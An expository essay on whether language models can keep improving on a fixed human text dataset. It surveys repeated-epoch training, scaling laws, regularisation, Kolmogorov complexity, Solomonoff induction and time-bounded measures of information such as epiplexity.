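# Can a model keep improving on a fixed human dataset? Simplicity bias, gradient-based search and the limits of finite data

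## What it means to use up a dataset

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what came before. Developers train the model by fitting these parameters to a large body of human writing. Training requires both text and computation, and the supply of computation is growing much faster. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training, the long first stage of fitting, grows about fourfold a year. If those rates hold for long, developers will have far more computation than new text to use it on, and will have to train on the old text again. Whether this repetition helps, and for how long, is an open research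 question with a mathematical side and an experimental side.

### Learning by predicting the next token

Training begins by cutting the text into tokens, units roughly the size of a short word or part of one. The model's weights start at random values. At each position in a stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand. The average penalty over many tokens is the loss, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits).

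An average loss of 3 nats per token corresponds to a probability of e^−3, or about one in twenty, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The loss on individual tokens can be far from the average. For example, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 and another to which it gave only 0.0028 also average out at 3 nats. A loss of about 3 is realistic for small research models. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text and reduced the loss to 2.946, equivalent to a choice among 19 tokens. A drop of 0.1 nats removes roughly a tenth of the equivalent choices, and many of the results in this field depend on differences of about that size.

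To lower the loss, the program computes its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss on the current batch of text would change if that weight moved slightly. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, fetches the next batch, and repeats. In one of Min's set-ups, a batch held 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, so one pass through the billion tokens took about 3,800 steps. Whatever grammar, facts or arithmetic the model learns, it learns because they help it predict the next token, since no step of the procedure targets them directly.

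### Repeated passes, overfitting and the choice between explanations

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Until recently, most developers of large language models trained for about one epoch, though the number of passes varied between parts of the dataset. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that this run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only about a fifth of the news articles in the collection.

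When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, it can lower its loss on that text by memorising it, so the training loss is no longer a reliable measure of improvement. Researchers therefore keep some text from the same source out of training and compute the loss on it, which is called the validation loss. From here on, "improvement" means a lower validation loss. A model is overfitting when its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss rises. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model trained for 100 epochs on a dataset 40 times smaller than the usual rule recommends for its size. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose for the remaining 84 epochs.

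Regularisation is any change to training that discourages fitting accidental detail. The main example is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if gradients keep increasing it. A pattern that recurs across thousands of documents produces such gradients far more often than a typing error on a single page does. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, raised weight decay to ten times its standard setting, and their measure of the damage from overfitting fell by about 70%. Batch size can also regularise training, even when it isn't chosen for that purpose. Min found that small batches gave lower validation loss than the large batches commonly used, probably because a gradient computed from little text is a noisy estimate, and the noise makes it harder to fit details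 exactly.

Different explanations can fit the same data equally well, and no amount of computation changes that. Suppose the training data are the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. If each number doubles the last, the next is 16. A cubic polynomial also passes through all four points exactly, and it makes the next number 15. The data fit both explanations equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such explanation over another. Any learner that makes predictions beyond its data has an inductive bias, whether or not its designer chose it.

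A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple functions, where what counts as simple depends on the architecture and the training method. A learner that builds its answers from polynomials can express the cubic simply but cannot produce exact doubling for ever. Doubling is very simple for a learner that can multiply its own last output by two. The hope that more computation on old data will produce better explanations depends largely on this bias. Many functions fit a finite text equally well, and the extra computation helps only if it moves the learner towards the ones that also hold on text it has not seen.

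### The scaling law and its data term

Loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that researchers fit formulas to small training runs and plan large ones from them. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs.

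The derivation compares three predictors. The first knows the statistics of the source perfectly. Its loss, E, is above zero because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. The second is the best model that N parameters can express, given unlimited data, and its loss is higher than E by A/N^a. The third is the model of that size produced by a single pass over D tokens, and its loss is higher than the second's by B/D^b. Splitting the loss into E and two gaps is exact, because it only adds and subtracts the same losses. The assumption is that each gap shrinks as a power of one quantity, N or D, and does not depend on the other.

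Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives a = 0.34, b = 0.28, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7 (the fitted value of E is covered in the discussion of measurement). With a billion parameters and a billion tokens, the parameter term is about 0.35 nats and the data term about 1.24. Making the model ten times larger lowers the parameter term to 0.16 but leaves the data term at 1.24, because that term depends only on D. Ten times as much text would lower it to about 0.65. These values are specific to one dataset and one way of cutting text into tokens, so they are not comparable with losses from other experiments, but the pattern is general. Without new text, enlarging the model moves the predicted loss toward a floor of E + B/D^b, which it never reaches. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a related law from theoretical assumptions and also finds that additional parameters yield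 negligible returns when data are the bottleneck.

A model at that floor may still be able to learn more from the same text, because the data term combines two shortfalls, both of which Hoffmann and colleagues identify. The D tokens are only a sample of the language, and the model has taken only one pass's worth of gradient steps on that sample. Repeating the data adds steps but doesn't enlarge the sample. The formula has no variable for these extra steps because, as Lovelace and colleagues point out, it assumes that every token is new.

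Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, amended the formula by replacing D with a quantity of "effective" data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes, the effective data amount to

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. For small R, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. For large R, the exponential vanishes and D′ levels off at U·(1 + R\*). Their experiments put R\* at about 15, so under this formula a billion tokens can never be worth more than about 16 billion fresh ones, however many times a model goes over them. The amended data term does shrink with repetition, then, but only down to a ceiling on effective data. Lovelace and colleagues found even this too optimistic at high repetition, since a formula that levels off cannot describe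 a loss that turns round and rises.

These formulas are empirical fits, not laws in the physicist's sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such curves as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the three-term sum is easy to interpret but often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. The three terms are therefore useful as vocabulary, but they do not prove that a limit exists.

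### Three meanings of "exhausted"

Calling a dataset exhausted may mean that a training run has used every token once. This is the weakest form of the claim, but most forecasts of when human text will run out rely on it, comparing the number of tokens developers will want with the number that exist. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models of various sizes on the same 100 million tokens, for various numbers of epochs. The best model had roughly 20 to 60 times the parameters and epochs that the single-pass rule recommends, and its loss was less than half that of the single-pass model. It also used about 7,000 times as much computation, a very poor use of computation when new text is available but possibly a good one when it isn't.

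A stronger claim is that further passes no longer lower the validation loss under a given method. This does happen. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) kept one training recipe fixed and fitted a curve to a large grid of small runs. For half a billion unique tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more computation to enlarge the model or repeat the data further raises the loss.

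But this kind of exhaustion is always relative to a list of choices. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines the best achievable loss only for a fixed architecture family, class of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), data distribution and evaluation protocol. If any of these changes, the best achievable loss may change too. Kim and colleagues showed how large the change can be with a fixed set of 200 million tokens. Their standard recipe overfitted when they used too many epochs or too many parameters. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, up to more than 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, towards an extrapolated limit of 3.43. This limit is a recipe floor, the loss that one training method approaches on a fixed dataset as computation grows without bound. They then trained several models separately on the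 same tokens and averaged their predictions. This combination, called an ensemble, lowered the floor to 3.34, and retuning the individual models for use in an ensemble lowered it to 3.27. These floors are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three models already achieved a loss below 3.43.

The strongest claim is that no method can learn any further regularity from the dataset. This can be true while the best possible loss from the dataset is still well above E, because E is the loss of a predictor that knows the whole source. For example, if the validation text names the capital of a small island and nothing in the training text bears on it, further study of the training text will not supply the name.

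Much of the argument about whether models are running out of data moves from the claim that one method can learn nothing more from a dataset to the claim that no method can. A single new method with a lower validation loss refutes the second claim, but no number of failed methods can establish it. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise when they used too much computation on fixed data, and wrote in 2023 that they expected appropriate regularisation to prevent this. Two years later, Kim and colleagues prevented it at the scale they tested. Anyone who had taken the earlier curves as showing the lowest loss the data allowed would have been wrong. A lower loss proves that the old method left something unlearned, but it is no evidence of how much the new one leaves.

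Whether a model can keep improving on a fixed human dataset is several questions. The first, a mathematical one, is what regularities the data contain and how many of them a learner with unlimited computation could recover. The second is how many of them gradient-based search finds. That has to be tested by experiment, because actual models find their weights by taking small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, and those steps may never reach an explanation that exists and would lower it further. The third is whether a model that predicts better has also found a better explanation. Validation loss measures prediction, and a model could in principle improve its predictions by accumulating more special cases, without getting any closer to the rule that produced them. The fourth is how to tell, when the loss stops falling, whether the dataset has nothing left to learn or the method has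 reached its limit.

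## Theory: what a fixed dataset holds for a learner with unlimited computation

A learner that could run every possible computer program for any length of time would not be limited by computation, so anything it failed to learn from a fixed text would be missing from the text. The mathematics of such learners dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found the same way to measure the information in a single object.

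### The shortest description of a dataset

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, on some fixed general-purpose computer. A line or two of code can print a million alternating ones and zeros, so their complexity is very low. A million flips of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such sequence can be printed by a program much shorter than the sequence itself. Complexity is therefore highest for random data, which has the least structure to learn, so it cannot by itself measure how much there is to learn from a dataset.

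A two-part description separates what is regular in the data from what is accidental. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of a table of astronomical observations, which one can describe by stating the laws of gravity and then the particular settings that produced the table. Formally, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data string x. The first part is the shortest program that lists S, which is K(S) bits long. The second part is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The sum of these two lengths, called the description length, is never less than K(x), apart from a small constant, because the two parts together are enough to print x.

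Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped a million times and lands heads exactly 900,000 times. Recording each flip with one bit takes a million bits. A code that gives short codewords to likely outcomes needs on average −0.9·log₂(0.9) − 0.1·log₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits per flip, or about 469,000 bits in all. A reader must know the bias to decode it. Ten bits are enough to state the bias to the nearest thousandth, and the rounding lengthens the rest by at most about two bits. Another method is to state the exact number of heads, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* encodes in log₂(n + 1) bits for n flips, or about 20 bits here. That is ten bits more than stating the bias, but it saves about ten bits on the rest, because the code only has to distinguish between sequences with exactly that many heads. Both methods give a total of about 469,006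 bits.

The ten or twenty bits that state the bias are the structural information in this dataset. The other 469,000 bits record which flips came up tails, and they don't help predict flip 1,000,001. A much shorter description of the data almost certainly doesn't exist. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, which is too few to give most sequences a short description. Among all the sequences with 900,000 heads, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its position in the list.

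### Where simplification ends

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed to follow this trade-off through models of every size. His structure function gives, for each budget of α bits, the smallest second part that any model within the budget allows:

h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

For the coin record, a model limited to almost no bits can only be the set of all million-bit strings, and the second part takes a million bits. Adding the number of heads to the model takes some 20 bits and shortens the second part by more than half a million, to about 469,000 bits. After that, adding detail to the model no longer reduces the total. For example, also listing the first thousand flips lengthens the model by about 469 bits and shortens the second part by about the same amount. At the extreme, the model contains only x itself, takes K(x) bits and leaves the second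 part empty.

The smallest model at which the total reaches K(x) is the minimal sufficient statistic. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, it expresses all the meaningful information in x, and its size in bits measures that information. This size is also called the sophistication of x, though definitions differ in which models they allow and how close the total must come to K(x). The coin record has a complexity of about 469,000 bits and a sophistication of about 20. Any larger model uses its additional bits to describe noise. This is overfitting, defined without validation text, and the model that contains only x is pure memorisation.

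Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, within each budget, the model with the shortest two-part description also fits the data about as well as any model can, up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. A model S fits x well if x is typical of S, meaning that x has no simple special property that most members of S lack. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that the result holds whether or not the process that produced the data is among the models under consideration. This matters for human writing because no one's candidate models include the process that produced it.

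The structure function need not fall as early as it does for the coin. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that almost any downward shape occurs for some string. For some strings, every small model fits badly and only a model nearly as complex as the data captures the structure. The fit can also stay poor as the complexity limit rises, then become perfect with a tiny further increase. A long stretch without progress is therefore weak evidence that a slightly more complex model wouldn't fit better.

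Still, an ideal learner can't keep finding shorter descriptions of a finite dataset forever, because description lengths are whole numbers of bits. Once it has found the minimal sufficient statistic, there is no regularity left to find. Where that point lies for human text is unknown. A model with a loss of 3 nats per token encodes a billion tokens in about 4.3 billion bits, not counting the bits needed to describe the model, but nobody knows what share of those bits is structure.

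### Why nobody can certify the end

Adriaans and Vitányi's *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* describes a search that runs all programs up to a given length in parallel, one step at a time. Whenever a program prints a set that contains the data, the search computes the resulting two-part description and keeps it if it is shorter than the best so far. Because there are finitely many such programs, the search reaches the shortest two-part description after finitely many changes and then keeps it.

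Nobody can tell when this has happened, because some shorter programs are always still running. Any one of them might eventually print a better model or might run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide which. Continuing the search can lower the upper bound on K(x), but we can never be sure that the bound has reached K(x).

The models found during the search can also get worse as the descriptions get shorter, even though the shortest description gives the model that best explains the data. Suppose the current model is the right one, but the program that states it takes 500 bits where 100 would do. A worse model that takes 100 bits to state and lengthens the second part by 300 bits still shortens the total by 100, so the search switches to it. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a switch is safe when the saving exceeds the waste in the old model's program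 by a small margin. The waste is generally uncomputable, so a learner cannot check this condition. They find the same effect in a computable code for learning finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem rules out a mathematical proof that a given description is the shortest, for all but short strings. Given a set of axioms and rules of proof, one can write a program that generates every proof in turn until it reaches a proof that some string has complexity above L, then prints that string and stops. The program contains the axioms, the rules, the search procedure and the number L. Writing down L takes only about log₂ L bits, so for a large enough L the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print, from fewer than L bits, a string proved to need more than L. No such proof can exist if the axioms prove nothing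 false.

The threshold is probably only a few kilobytes, which is enough to hold axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics and a program that checks proofs. Nearly all strings have complexity above this threshold, but nobody can prove that from these axioms for any particular string.

This is consistent with our confidence about the coin, because there we knew that a coin had produced the record, and the counting argument concerned the whole set of possible records. Someone who is given the same million bits without their history cannot exclude a hidden rule. The output of a good pseudo-random number generator also looks like coin flips, yet a short program and a seed describe it completely. Human text also comes without a specification of its source, so no one can prove the strongest claim of exhaustion, that no method could find any further regularity in a dataset, though it may well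 be true of some datasets.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Prediction needs more than the shortest description, because many programs fit the data so far. Solomonoff's method uses all of them at once. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this method for a learner that sees a sequence of ones and zeros and gives a probability for each next bit.

The learner's candidates are all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. Each candidate μ gets a starting weight w(μ), usually 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the candidates. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the observation, then rescales the weights. A second epoch would not help this learner,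 because the weights already account for all the evidence after one pass and a second pass would count the same evidence twice.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the method works. The average assigns a whole sequence a probability that is a sum of positive terms, one of which is w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns, so the sum is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most −log₂ w(μ), which is K(μ) bits. This bound holds for every candidate and for sequences of any length.

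The best-known form of the guarantee follows in two steps. Suppose μ is the true source. The expected excess loss at each bit is then the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the learner's, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. For a choice between two outcomes, a result called Pinsker's inequality makes the relative entropy, in nats, at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Since K(μ) bits are K(μ)·ln 2 nats,

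expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where the total runs over the entire infinite sequence. A law of 1,000 bits, which would fit into 125 characters of text, allows at most about 347 units of error in all. If the law fixes every bit exactly, a prediction of 50% costs a quarter of a unit, so the learner can be reduced to guessing at most 1,386 times. The loss bound is tighter still for such a law. Each time the learner gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen no more than 1,000 times. A few thousand informative observations are enough for an ideal learner to predict almost as well as if it knew the law.

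That claim depends heavily on the word "informative". The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Two laws may agree on the first billion bits and differ afterwards. A learner that has seen only those bits has made few mistakes but still cannot tell which law is true.

The guarantee also weakens as the source gets more complex. Human writing reflects some short laws and an enormous number of unrelated facts about people, places and events. If specifying the source of a text collection took a billion bits, the bound would permit an average excess of one bit, or 0.69 nats, per token over a billion tokens, which is a large gap in language modelling. The theorem therefore guarantees learning from little data only when the source can be described by short laws, and a long list of unrelated facts can't be.

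No computer can carry out the method exactly. Sterkenburg retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing, as the next bit, one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable pattern, so an ideal learner that succeeds on every computable pattern cannot be computable. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by widening the class of candidates to include some that a computer can only approximate from below. The resulting predictions are still uncomputable, and someone who approximates them never knows how close the current approximation is.

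### The choice of programming language

All these quantities depend on the language the programs are written in. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so changing the language changes K(x) by at most the interpreter's length, whatever x is. For two fixed languages, the difference per symbol tends to zero as the sequence grows.

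Sterkenburg points out that this helps little when the data are fixed and the language is still open, because two languages can then differ by any amount in how they rate a particular sequence. Somebody could design a language in which a one-bit command prints the whole of a given dataset. Such a language is absurd, but the theory provides no grounds for rejecting it. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs makes the method reliable, since the proof requires only that every candidate start with some positive weight. The error bound does depend on the weights, and its K(μ) term applies only if the learner has given μ the matching weight.

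The choice of programming language matters less as the dataset grows. An interpreter between two ordinary languages may take some thousands of bits, which is negligible beside the billions of bits in a text collection but not beside a 1,000-bit law. If the same law takes 5,000 bits in another language, the bound rises from 347 units of error to about 1,733. With a small dataset, the choice of language may therefore determine which explanation ranks first.

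Researchers in machine learning have proposed Solomonoff induction as an ideal that neural networks approximate. Sterkenburg is sceptical. For any computable method, one can pick a language and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation, so the label does not distinguish neural networks from any other computable method. An approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks researchers would do better to study the inductive bias that their method has. This is a strong argument against using the theory to explain why a particular method works. The theorems about what a finite dataset can hold are still valid, provided the choice of language is stated as an assumption.

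### Physics from three frames of a falling apple

Writers on artificial intelligence have long disagreed about these limits. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 receives a message in flickering stars, one bit per second. Each frame of the message has 4,194,304 bits, and ten years pass between frames. After the first frame, researchers have narrowed the field to two theories of the senders' universe. The second frame eliminates one theory, the third forces a major revision of the physics, and the fourth adds little. Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might rank Newtonian mechanics higher.

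He grants that one more bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, but argues that this theoretical limit lies far above anything people achieve. The arithmetic is consistent with his claim. A 1,000-bit law starts with a weight of 2^−1,000, so making it a serious candidate takes about 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour, and a single frame in the story has four thousand times as many bits. His claim is also compatible with Adriaans and Vitányi's theorem that no procedure can infer a model much more complex than the data without a corresponding amount of additional information. The theorem doesn't rule out recovering a short law from a large image, though it does rule out recovering a million unrelated facts from a short message.

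titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, answered in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames contain the wrong kind of evidence. They show an object accelerating downwards. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing, and so would a world where the ground simply pulls on everything. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. What separated Einstein's theory from Newton's was, among other things, a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal had also illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, made by software with neither theory of gravity in it.

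Bayes' rule supports the core of this reply. The ideal learner updates its weights by multiplying the weight of each theory by the probability that the theory gave to the frames. If Newtonian gravity and general relativity give the same pixels the same probabilities, the ratio of their weights stays the same after three frames, or after three billion similar ones. Only the starting weights favour one theory over the other, and those come from the choice of language. Yudkowsky allows for this when he states the limit, adding that redundant bits and bits uncorrelated with the question carry no information about it.

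Whether his claim about the apple is true therefore depends on what "consideration" means. In a weak sense it is true, because a Solomonoff learner has every computable theory under consideration, including general relativity, before it sees any data. If the claim is that three frames would give the learner a reason to prefer general relativity, the theorems don't support it. titotal noticed the weaker reading and set it aside, reasoning that writing down an equation is not the same as deducing it.

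Some of titotal's other arguments are weaker. One is that Ockham's razor counts against Newtonian gravity, because the theory requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. But description length barely penalises size, since writing 10²⁵ takes only a few more bits than writing 10². Another is that whoever simulated an apple would leave out general relativity to save effort, but this concerns running time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. The bound on total error also limits the harm from ambiguity. While two theories agree on everything the learner sees, uncertainty about which is true doesn't make its predictions worse. When the theories start to disagree, the resulting error is at most the complexity of the true one.

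Human text is a much better dataset for this purpose than a few frames of video, since it includes the astronomers' reports on Mercury. But it has the same kind of gap wherever nobody made the decisive observation or wrote it down, and in those cases an ideal learner can only divide its belief among the remaining explanations.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives an example of data that lacks the needed information: a person has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the third sibling's sex from that. The post grants, for the sake of argument, that three images of an apple might contain enough information to discover gravity. Its main objection is that no learner could make that inference, because conclusions have to be built step by step from earlier ones. Similarly, a map fully determines the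 shortest route through a few hundred cities, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe.

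## Theory: what a learner with limited computation can extract

In one sense, working out what a text implies adds no information. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, which looks like an objection to the idea of getting more out of old text by computing for longer.

### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let W be the part of the world that a text is about, X the text, and Y anything a computer produces from X, with or without random numbers of its own. The data processing inequality is

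I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The result of a computation never carries more information about the world than its input did. For example, the weights of a model after a hundred epochs can't settle any question that the training text leaves open. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a program's output can exceed that of its input by at most the length of the program, plus a constant.

The inequality doesn't rule out gains from further epochs, because it limits a model's information about W to what the text contains, not to what earlier models learned. The second pass uses X again, so the resulting weights depend on X as well as on the weights after the first pass. They may carry more information about W, up to I(X;W). A model trained only on text written by an earlier model, and never on X, can't have more information about W than the earlier model has.

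Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. The product determines the primes, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has the product already has all the information about the primes, and factoring it adds none. But nobody knows how to factor a number of that size on an existing computer.

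### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) redefines information for an observer with limited computation. One of its motivating examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, so under classical theory the trained network contains almost no information, even though its weights take up megabytes and it plays better than any human.

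Their definition considers only programs that finish within T(n) steps on data of n bits. Within that limit, a program must be able to compute the probability of any given string, and also to turn random bits into strings that occur with those probabilities. Among these programs, P\* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the whole dataset, treated as a random draw from its source. E is the average over such draws. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X), and it measures the structural information that a program with time limit T can use. The second term, computed for P\*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part that still looks random within that limit. For the record of biased coin flips, P\* only has to encode the bias, and the rest remains entropy however large T is.

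Finzi and colleagues prove that the simpler plan of adding a time limit to sophistication, the measure of structure in a single string, fails. A short program that runs any other program for a fixed number of steps and then stops would count as the model for every string, and everything specific to the string would move into the second part of the description. Every string would then have the same small amount of structure. Averaging over the datasets a source could have produced avoids this problem.

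The definition limits how long P\* may run, but not how long it may take to find. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related point, describing epiplexity as a static, in-principle quantity that is independent of how learning is carried out. Finzi and colleagues do count training time when they measure epiplexity, because the programs they measure contain instructions for retraining a network. But the formal quantity depends on which fast programs exist, and a learner may fail to find them.

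### Data with a short explanation that looks like noise

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input length. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

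Suppose a generator G turns a seed of k = 256 bits into n = one billion bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 256 bits, since the seed is the only source of uncertainty. For efficient programs, Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues gives a very different value:

n − 2 − n·ε < H ≤ n + c  and  S ≤ c + n·ε

Here c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage that any efficient test has in distinguishing the output from random bits. Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as the seed and the output grow. For a good generator n·ε is negligible, so nearly all of the billion bits count as noise and almost none as structure.

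To prove this, suppose a fast program P saves at least t bits on certain strings, meaning it gives each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is among them with a probability of at most 2^−t. Checking whether P saves t bits on a string is an efficient test, so generator output must pass it with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these bounds over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average saving of at most 1 + n·ε bits. A trivial program that gives all strings equal probability already achieves a total of n plus a constant, so P\* can't use more than a few bits for structure.

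The theorem averages over seeds. Any single output file has a short, fast program, which consists of G and the seed that produced the file. But an efficient search that recovered such programs from the files alone would break the generator, because it would succeed on the generator's files and fail on truly random ones, which have no short programs. A dataset can therefore have a very short explanation that no feasible search finds. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a similar result for program search. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of targets that each have a short, fast program, but every polynomial-time method fails to find such a program for almost all of them.

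The difficulty of a search also depends on what the searcher can observe. In one of Silva's examples, a program has k yes-or-no choices, and only the correct combination reproduces any of the target. A search that learns only how much of the target each candidate reproduces needs at least (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 537 million for k = 30. In a related family where the score can improve one choice at a time, 16 attempts are enough on average. In the first example, a method that analyses the target instead of scoring candidates can work out all 30 choices from the target's first number, with a few arithmetic operations for each. Silva's lower bound covers methods such as evolutionary search and simulated annealing, but not gradient descent, which also uses the slope of the loss. The slope doesn't help where the loss is flat, though.

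Complexity theorists have tied the general question to cryptography. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if the length of the shortest fast program for a string is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets a small but not negligible share of strings wrong. In the other direction, *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a result by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima that sequences generated by any time-bounded process are learnable, under assumptions that include the absence of one-way functions.

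It is unclear how much this barrier affects human text, because writers mostly don't try to hide structure the way designers of cryptographic generators do. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in their survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, that the intractable problems are very general and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The theorems rule out a guarantee that more computation will always find a short explanation, but they don't show that the explanations behind human writing are infeasible to find.

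### Can deterministic computation create information?

Finzi and colleagues apply their definitions to three classical results that seem to conflict with machine learning practice. The most relevant to a fixed dataset is that deterministic processing cannot increase information. It can for an observer with limited computation. The generator, for example, turns 256 bits of entropy into a billion for such an observer. The added information is all noise, so they looked for a process that also creates structure.

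One experiment trained transformers on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the transformers had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset held 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they soon predicted almost perfectly, and the measured entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under the chaotic rule 30, they made no progress, so the measured entropy was maximal and the epiplexity close to zero. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high.

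These values describe the transformers more than the data. Simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, far less work than a transformer does on the same row, and the program for it is very short. So by the strict definition, all three datasets have almost no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity at these budgets. Finzi and colleagues list using a fixed architecture as a source of error and expect such errors to be small in most cases, but for rule 30 the error is nearly the whole measured value. Silva's search system did find a short program for a different rule 30 task, the sequence of states in the central column. The program generates the first 500 bits of that column and is 74.5 bits long in the system's own instruction code. So data that look like noise to one method can have a regularity that another finds.

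### Does the order of the data matter?

In Shannon's theory, the total information in X and Y is the same whichever is observed first, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). Theorem 13 of Finzi and colleagues shows that this symmetry fails for efficient programs if there are one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange the set of n-bit strings. If X is a random n-bit string and Y = f(X) for such a permutation f, a program that predicts X first needs n bits for X and almost none for Y, because f is easy to compute. A program that predicts Y first also needs n bits for Y, but it then needs more than any fixed multiple of log n bits for X, although Y fully determines X.

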